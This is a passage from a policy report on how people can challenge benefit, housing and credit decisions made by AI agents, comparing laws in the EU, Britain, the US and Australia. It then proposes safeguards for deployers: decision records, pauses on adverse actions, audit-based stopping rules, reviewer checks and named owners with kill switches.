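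Dana would still have a strong appeal in Australia. Social security law treats a computer's decision as the secretary's own, so she could use the usual internal review and tribunal appeal. The secretary can continue some payments during a review but does not have to. The government accepted recommendation 18.1, which called for pausing debt recovery during a dispute, but promised only to keep improving its practice within existing law.

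The table shows what Dana would get in each place. It leaves out the Platform Work Directive, which does not cover benefits.

| | Notice of AI use | Explanation | Human review | Power to reverse | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | If "solely" automated | If "solely" automated | Depends on the authorising law | Through national appeals | No |
| EU AI Act | From December 2027 at the earliest | Since August 2026, but open to dispute | No | No | No |
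| Britain | If no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, on the same condition | On request, on the same condition | Through the tribunal | Not in general |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No | No | "When appropriate", unless waived | Through existing appeals | No, though the Constitution may require a hearing first |
| Australia | Advised in guidance | Reasons under general law | Yes | Yes | At the secretary's discretion |

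### Why a human signature can remove a right

Lawmakers have a practical reason to grant these rights only for fully automated decisions. Nearly every official uses software, and a rule that applied whenever a computer helped would cover even one who just looked up an address. Lawmakers can also argue that a human decision-maker is already the safeguard the law is trying to provide.

But an organisation can avoid the rule by having a person sign off on the decision, which takes much less work than a proper check. Requiring "meaningful" human involvement makes this harder, but the organisation holds the evidence of what its staff did. A test of how much the AI contributed is easier to apply, and the Platform Work Directive, the American memorandum and the Australian guidance each use a version of it. Dana could show that the agent had supplied the figure of $1,060 without having to know how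 long anyone spent reading it.

California, by contrast, narrowed its rules. Its privacy regulator first proposed covering technology that substantially helped a human to decide. After businesses objected to the cost, the regulator limited the rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Companies must comply with the final rules by 1 January 2027. Review does not count as human involvement if the reviewer cannot interpret the system's output or lacks authority to change the decision.

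### An explanation from a bank or landlord

Suppose a large landlord in California uses the same faulty payslip reader and rejects Dana's application for a flat. The state's new rules cover housing, lending, education, employment and healthcare. The landlord must tell her in advance about the automated system and normally let her opt out. It does not have to offer an opt-out if she can appeal to a human reviewer who must consider the information she provides and has the authority to overturn the decision.

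That is close to a proper internal review, but the reviewer still works for the landlord and may confirm the rejection. Few laws require even this much for private decisions. American lenders, for example, must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, whatever software they use, but they do not have to reconsider the refusal. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate personal data but does not generally require a new decision based on the correction.

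Businesses can reasonably reply that nobody has a legal right to a particular loan or flat, whereas someone who meets the conditions for a benefit is entitled to it. A tribunal that could order a bank to lend would also be risking the bank's money. This is a good argument against letting an outsider make the final decision, but it does not justify refusing to reconsider after a proven error, since the bank could apply its own lending standards to the correct figures.

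The AI Act does not address reversal for a different reason: it is largely a product-safety law, which regulates the system and leaves the decision itself to other areas of law. This works tolerably well for the decision about Dana's benefit, because social security law provides an appeal, but there may be no law that lets her appeal the decision about her flat.

### One correction and everyone else

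People hold almost all of these rights individually. If Dana proves that the agent counted bus fares as wages, none of the general rules on automated decisions clearly obliges the agency to look for other claimants with the same problem. From December 2027, the AI Act will require suppliers to correct high-risk systems that they believe break its rules, but correcting a system does not compensate the people it has already refused. The Platform Work Directive goes furthest, because it requires a platform that loses a challenge to prevent similar decisions in future, but it does not require the platform to reopen old ones.

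Agencies and businesses have reasons to resist a wider duty. A single case may depend on unusual facts, and reopening old files can be impractical, as the Australian government argued about income apportionment. These objections are weaker when an organisation can search its records for one specific fault.

A public auditor could look for such faults without waiting for anyone to appeal. In Recommendation 17.2, the royal commission asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness and how easy the systems are to use. The government accepted this recommendation too, but gave no date for deciding whether to create or expand such a body.

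## What a deployer of AI agents should put in place

A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI agent for real decisions, can go further than the law requires. Past failures support nine requirements.

In the table, "inquiry" means an official investigation called for the step. "Proposal" means the step comes from published guidance or research. "Inference" means the step follows from how a system failed, but no inquiry called for it in this form.

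| Requirement | Failure behind it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A decision record | Robodebt's system did not mark averaged debts, so staff had to open every file | Inquiry for the marker, proposal for agent logs |
| Notice confirmed as received | Michigan did not follow up thousands of returned letters | Inference |
| No adverse finding from silence alone | Michigan treated a missing reply as fraud | Inference |
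| A pause on hard-to-reverse actions | Australia kept collecting averaged debts after it gave up averaging | Inquiry for disputed debts, inference for other actions |
| A human reviewer with time, new evidence and power to reverse | South Africa's grant tribunal cannot accept new evidence | Proposal, with inference on time |
| A search for similar cases after each reversal | Robodebt officials applied each tribunal ruling to one person | Inquiry for significant rulings, inference for the rest |
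| Publication of outcomes | Rulings against averaging stayed private | Inquiry for rulings, inference for statistics |
| Repair without individual claims | Only 15 per cent of people answered a letter about possible compensation | Inference |
| A named person who must answer or stop the agent | An Australian department took almost ten months to stop unlawful cancellations | Proposal for the name, inference for the duty |

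The deadlines and sample sizes suggested below are also inferences. A deployer could reasonably choose others, provided it sets them before seeing the results.

### Which decisions need the full set

Few organisations could afford to provide all nine for every small refund. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by a Singapore government agency, describes how Dayos, a software company, sorted the work of an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review it. The agent resets passwords by itself. It can diagnose a failed connection between systems, but an engineer must approve the repair. It does not handle security changes.

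Severity and reversibility are the right things to measure, but IMDA judges reversibility by whether someone can easily restore the data or system that the agent changed. By that standard, stopping a person's benefits is reversible because an agency can restart them with one command, even though the person may have been evicted in the meantime. For consequential decisions, the deployer should judge reversibility by what the person could get back and how long that would take.

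A decision should therefore get the full set if a mistake could do either of these things:

- take away or withhold something the person depends on, such as income, housing, care, work, liberty or legal status
- cause a loss, in the time a review normally takes, that a later payment could not put right

All other decisions need a basic set of safeguards: a decision record, a notice with reasons, human review on request and a search for similar cases. The search matters even when the sums are small. If one fault causes an agent to wrongly refuse 10,000 refunds of $60 each, customers lose $600,000 in total, but perhaps none of them thinks $60 is worth an appeal.

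| Decision | Severity | Reversibility | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop refuses a $60 refund | Low | High, because the shop can pay later | Basic set |
| A platform closes a shopper's account | Low | High, if it keeps the data and any balance | Basic set |
| A platform closes a driver's account | High, because the driver loses work | Low, because unpaid bills build up | Full set |
| An agency stops a benefit | High | Low, because back pay does not undo an eviction | Full set |

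If a company cannot tell what an account is for, it should assume that someone depends on it.

Under this rule, deployers that make their decisions easier to undo can put less in place. A photo service that deletes files when it closes an account needs the full set, but one that keeps them for a year could manage with the basic set. Fast reviews have the same effect. A household might cope without a disputed $400 for three days, but perhaps not for 38 weeks. The Commonwealth Ombudsman gives 38 weeks as the average time Australia's general tribunal took to resolve a case in the 11 months to May 2024.

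The Australian Government's guidance on contestability uses a broader test, which covers any action with a "legal or significant effect". That includes effects on contractual rights, so a refused refund could qualify. The test works well for deciding who should get a notice, because notices are easy to send, but it is far too broad for deciding which decisions also need a pause and a random audit.

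### What the decision record contains

The record should let someone who was not involved in the decision re-examine it. The table applies this requirement to the case of Dana, whose benefit stopped because an agent counted bus fare refunds as wages.

| Field | What to store | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The decision, the amount and the date it takes effect | Benefit and housing supplement stopped |
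| Inputs | Every document and record, as the agent received it | Payslip photo, employer's report, her reply |
| Rules | The version of the law and guidance that the agent used | The $1,000 limit, but not the page on refunded expenses |
| System | Model version, instructions, settings and permissions | The version that ran that night |
| Actions | Each search, message and command, with its result and time | The question to Dana, then the command to stop payment |
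| Method tags | A short code for how the agent established each key fact | "Earnings: payslip total" |
| Human checks | Who checked the decision, what they opened and for how long | One official, 90 seconds, payslip not opened |
| Notice | What the deployer sent, by which route, and proof of receipt | Letter, with no proof of receipt yet |
| Later history | Challenges, results, reasons and repayments | Empty until she appeals |

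Method tags are the easiest field to overlook. They would let staff find, in one search, every case that could have Dana's problem, instead of opening files one at a time.

Published guidance supports most of the other fields. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, which sets technical standards for Australian government agencies, calls on them to keep the prompts, inputs and outputs they need for their records. IMDA recommends logs that nobody can delete.

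The addendum suggests recording the reasoning that a model writes before it answers as a way to explain decisions, while IMDA warns that this reasoning may not be a faithful explanation. A deployer should keep the text because it may contain clues about the decision, but should check any reasons in it against the log of actions before putting them in a notice.

Part of the record may belong to the company that supplied the agent. IMDA advises deployers to ask suppliers for logs of the tools an agent used, and to narrow the agent's task or find another supplier if they cannot get them. An agent without these logs is unsuitable for any decision that needs the full set of records.

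A deployer could test the records each quarter by giving 20 randomly chosen closed cases to someone who worked on none of them. That person should be able to explain each decision without asking the agent. Records this detailed are also a privacy risk, so the deployer should limit who can open them and delete them once nobody can appeal or pursue a debt.

### Before the decision takes effect

Confirmation means some sign that a notice reached the person, such as a reply, a phone conversation or a message opened in an online account. Proof of posting is not enough, because it shows only that a letter was sent, and neither is a general email asking someone to check their account. If there is no sign after 14 days, staff should delay the decision and try another way to reach the person.

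If someone does not reply after three attempts to contact them by at least two routes, an official could go ahead, but only with evidence that would justify the decision even if the person had replied and denied everything. Payroll records showing wages in the right fortnight would be enough, unlike an averaged annual figure. The person would lose the chance to add evidence, but the official could not treat their silence as evidence against them.

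People may also fail to respond because they are ill or homeless. The Robodebt royal commission recommended that Services Australia add a marker to a person's record when their circumstances affect their ability to respond. The marker would never expire automatically, and staff would have to contact the person before removing it. An agent that finds one of these markers should pass the case to a human.

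During the pause, the agent should be able to propose stopping a benefit but lack the technical permission to stop one. IMDA prefers this kind of control to a written instruction because a model may fail to follow one. Staff can test the control by telling the agent to stop payments to a dummy account and checking that the system blocks the attempt.

IMDA also recommends blocking an action by default when the human who should approve it is unreachable. A benefit agency has to make sure this default blocks the decision to stop a benefit, not the next payment. Blocking the payment would cut off the recipient without human approval, which the safeguard is meant to prevent.

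A pause does not help new applicants, since they have no payment to protect. They need a quick review, perhaps within five working days, or a provisional payment if the review takes longer.

Some actions cannot wait. If a thief appears to be emptying a bank account, the agent should immediately freeze the account rather than close it, because a freeze is easier to undo. A human should review the freeze within one working day.

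### What the reviewer does, and what happens next

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes impartial review with published timelines, access for reviewers, and remedies that correct both the outcome and the rule. To apply this to an agent's decision, a deployer needs a reviewer who took no part in it, can open the whole record, accepts new evidence by phone or in writing, and can restore a payment without anyone's permission.

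The reviewer also needs enough time. A deployer can time some careful reviews before it sets any quota, then hire enough reviewers to work at that pace. This internal review should come before any appeal to a tribunal and should not replace the right to one.

After each reversal, the reviewer should record one of three reasons: a new fact about the person, a mistake that could recur, or a faulty rule. If Dana had found a missing document, her case might end there. A misread payslip could recur, so someone should search for similar cases within 30 days. Settlements and corrections made over the phone should also count as reversals, because most Robodebts were changed without a ruling.

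The deployer should then repay everyone who lost money because of the fault, using the payment details it already holds. That includes people who appealed on the same point and lost, whom the Robodebt refunds left out. The search may also find people who received too much. They are entitled to a notice and a review like anyone else, and the deployer should not quietly deduct the money from what it owes others.

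A deployer should publish the appeal figures that the Commonwealth Ombudsman wants agencies to report to their executives, such as waiting times, reversals and settlements. It should also publish the number of adverse decisions, the error rate in its random audits, the faults it has found and the number of people it has repaid. Outsiders could then see how many other decisions the deployer corrected after a reversal.

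### Someone who must answer or stop the agent

Australian government policy now requires agencies to keep a register of their uses of AI and name an accountable owner for each, according to ACS (2025), a professional body for technology workers. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) set the first new requirement to begin on 15 June 2026 and the rest to begin in December.

Naming an owner in a register helps but is not enough, since Robodebt had many senior officials with formal responsibility for it. The owner should also have a duty to respond to credible warnings, including legal advice, a failed audit, concerns from front-line staff, and a reversal that points to a faulty rule. The royal commission wanted managers to review and answer feedback from front-line staff.

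The owner would have ten working days to either stop the agent or explain in writing why it may lawfully continue. If the owner does neither, the agent's permission to make adverse decisions should expire automatically. This addresses the kind of delay seen in the Targeted Compliance Framework.

The owner also needs a working off switch. The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to set minimum technical requirements for "kill switches" and connect them to operational controls.

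An owner who wants to keep a profitable system running could give a poor excuse in the written answer, so the answer should go to the organisation's auditors and to any tribunal that hears a case on the same point. Robodebt's lawyers could mark Carney's ruling as unimportant because nobody outside the department saw the form.

### A stopping rule

Suppose an agent decides 50,000 claims a month and the deployer tolerates an error rate of 2 per cent. Each month, auditors fully re-examine 500 claims drawn at random. If exactly 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, the sample will contain 10 errors on average, but the number will vary by chance. A deployer that paused the agent whenever the sample contained more than 10 errors would pause it in about 42 per cent of months, even though its error rate was within the tolerated limit.

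A better rule is to pause when the sample contains 18 or more errors. The number of errors follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 500 tosses of a biased coin.

| True error rate | Average errors in the sample | Chance of a pause that month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 1.3% |
| 3% | 15 | 25% |
| 4% | 20 | 71% |
| 5% | 25 | 94% |

The rule would raise a false alarm about once in six years, and in the first month it would nearly always catch an agent with an error rate of 5 per cent. It is slower to catch a smaller rise. At 3 per cent, the agent makes 500 more wrong decisions a month than the deployer tolerates, and the chance of a pause within six months is 82 per cent. With a larger sample, the deployer would find the problem sooner.

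The rule depends on accurate auditors. In the earlier model, reviewers wrongly flagged 5 per cent of correct decisions. If auditors did the same, even a perfect agent would receive 25 flags on average in a sample of 500, and the rule would pause it in 94 per cent of months. A second auditor should confirm each error before it counts.

The overall error rate can also be low even when many refusals are wrong. If the agent refuses 5,000 of the 50,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly, and makes no other errors, one refusal in five is a mistake. But its overall error rate is exactly 2 per cent, so the rule will rarely stop it. The deployer should draw a separate sample of refusals, with its own limit, and keep the general sample to find errors in people's favour.

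A pause should start automatically. During the pause, the agent makes no adverse decisions, existing payments continue, and staff handle urgent cases. The agent resumes adverse decisions only after someone has found the cause of the problem and a fresh sample of its proposed decisions has passed.

The 2 per cent tolerance covers errors that nobody has yet traced to a cause. It still allows 1,000 wrong decisions a month, and it does not justify leaving a known fault in place.

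### Why appeals need their own count

Adding successful appeals to the errors that the audit finds would make the measured error rate too high, because people are more likely to appeal when a decision is wrong. Suppose the sample of 500 contains the expected 10 errors, or 2 per cent, while 300 other people appeal and 150 of them win. Combining the two groups gives 160 errors in 800 cases, or 20 per cent.

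The combined figure would also change with the number of appeals, so the agency could avoid a pause by discouraging them. If it made appealing so difficult that only 30 people tried and 15 won, the figure would fall to 4.7 per cent even though the agent had not improved.

Some people in the random sample will also appeal. Their cases should stay in the sample, because removing them would take out more wrong decisions than right ones and make the agent look better than it is.

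Appeals should have a different trigger for pausing decisions, based on what went wrong rather than how often. A fault that affects 100 of the 50,000 claims adds only 0.2 percentage points to the error rate, so it would rarely trigger the stopping rule, but one successful appeal could reveal it. The deployer should then pause that type of decision while it searches for the other affected claims.

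### Cost and delay

The full set of measures is affordable on invented but plausible numbers. If 5 per cent of the 5,000 people refused each month appeal and each review takes an hour, the reviews take 250 hours. The 500 audits, also at an hour each, take another 500 hours. Together, this work requires about five full-time staff. The agency would need about 85 if officials decided all 50,000 claims themselves at 15 minutes each.

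Costs would rise with more appeals, but even if half of those refused appealed, appeals and audits together would need about 20 staff, less than a quarter of the 85. Searches and repayments after a serious fault could cost much more, but the fault causes that expense, which grows the longer nobody looks for it.

If a project would save money only if nobody checked its results, as seemed to be the case with Robodebt, the deployer should consider a simpler system. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia's cyber security centre and five partner agencies advise organisations to consider lower-risk alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes.

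A slow review can also cost the agency money. If it pays a benefit of A$800 a fortnight to someone who turns out not to qualify, it may lose A$800 after two weeks and A$6,400 after 16. The remedy is a faster review, which also helps people whose appeals are justified. If an AI agent saves the agency months of work, the agency can spend a few days checking the cases that matter most.

### Appeals made only to gain time

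A fee would discourage people who appeal only to prolong the pause, but also people with good cases. Social security appeals at Australia's tribunal are free, while the Commonwealth Ombudsman lists fees of A$1,121 to A$3,496 in other divisions of the tribunal. Even the lowest of those fees would have exceeded Matthew Chaplin's debt of A$911.98.

Quick decisions are a better deterrent, as with disputed debts. The deployer can also refuse a second pause when a person repeats an argument without new evidence. It should not treat a losing appeal as proof of bad faith, since many people lose honest appeals.

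### Disclosure that helps fraud

If a deployer explains exactly how its agent works, dishonest claimants could learn how to get past it. This fear is reasonable for the signals an agency uses to choose whom to investigate. If people know that claims above a certain amount get an extra check, some will claim just under that amount.

The reasons for a decision are different. Dana needs to know that the agent used earnings of $1,060 and a limit of $1,000. The limit is already public, and the payslip is hers. To cheat using this information, someone would have to submit a false payslip, which the agency has to guard against anyway.

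The deployer can keep its investigation signals confidential, but someone independent should examine them. In the Netherlands, parents did not know that the tax authority's risk model used their nationality, so they could not object. The royal commission recommended that independent experts have access to rules and algorithms. This would address the problem if the experts could see the confidential parts under a duty of secrecy.

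### Reviewers who approve by habit

An official who has approved 200 good recommendations may not read the next one carefully. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what an agent proposes, and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean they are approving proposals without thinking.

When an official approves every recommendation, the official may be missing errors, or the agent's recommendations may be good. Random audits can help to tell which. If audits show that 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, an official who reads 300 in a day should see about six errors. The chance of seeing none is only 0.2 per cent, so an official who approves all 300 has almost certainly missed at least one error.

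A deployer can test reviewers by adding recommendations with known mistakes to their queue and counting how many they catch. The system must withdraw any that reviewers miss before they affect a real person. If reviewers catch few of the mistakes, the deployer should first suspect the workload, because retraining will not help someone who has 90 seconds for each file.

IMDA also suggests asking reviewers for a written justification before they approve or reject a high-risk action. This slows reviewers down at first, but they may soon start pasting in the same sentence. It would be harder to answer by habit if they were asked which document settled the question, and the deployer could check the log to see whether they had opened it.

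### What the 2026 frameworks leave out

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI and the addendum from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency are strong on controlling an agent but weak on what happens to a person it has wronged. Singapore released the first version of its framework in January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. IMDA revised it in May after more than 60 companies commented. The Australian agency announced its addendum in June.

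| | IMDA | Digital Transformation Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Logs that nobody can delete | Prompts, inputs and outputs |
| Hard-to-reverse actions | Human approval beforehand | A human able to intervene |
| Responsible person | Yes | Yes |
| Challenge by the person affected | A contact for dissatisfied users | None |
| Pause during a challenge | None | None |
| Search for similar cases | None | None |
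| Repair | None | Technical rollback only |

The Australian Government's contestability guidance fills part of the gap for the government's own agencies by covering notice and existing review rights. It does not provide for a pause, search or automatic repair either.

NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*, issued with other cyber security agencies, defines its subject more narrowly as security, including risks that arise from an agent's own behaviour. An agent could meet a high standard of security and still wrongly stop Dana's benefit without being attacked or exceeding its permissions.

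The Digital Transformation Agency's monitoring list has a similar gap. It covers many measures, including errors, unexpected behaviour, processor use and how much text an agent handles, but not appeals or how often they succeed. A dashboard built from this list could show no problems in a month when half the appeals heard succeeded.

Australia has also added a committee that will advise agencies on high-risk uses of AI before they deploy them, according to GovTech Review's *Federal government announces new AI Review Committee* (2026). Its advice is not binding, so an agency could set it aside, as Robodebt's planners did with their lawyers' warning.

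A bill that the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced in September 2026 would have more force. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would make agencies assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and, with some exceptions, keep discretionary judgements out of automated systems. Automatic cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework skipped that kind of judgement. OPAX, a site that tracks parliament, had recorded no vote on the bill by 7 September.

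The gap in the agent frameworks comes partly from whom they count as a user. IMDA's two kinds of user are people who interact with an agent, such as customers, and employees who use one in their work. Someone whose benefits are stopped by an agent may be neither. In IMDA's case study of X0PA, a company whose agents help screen job applicants, recruiters can override the agent's recommendations and send feedback to improve it. The case study describes no way for a rejected applicant to do either.
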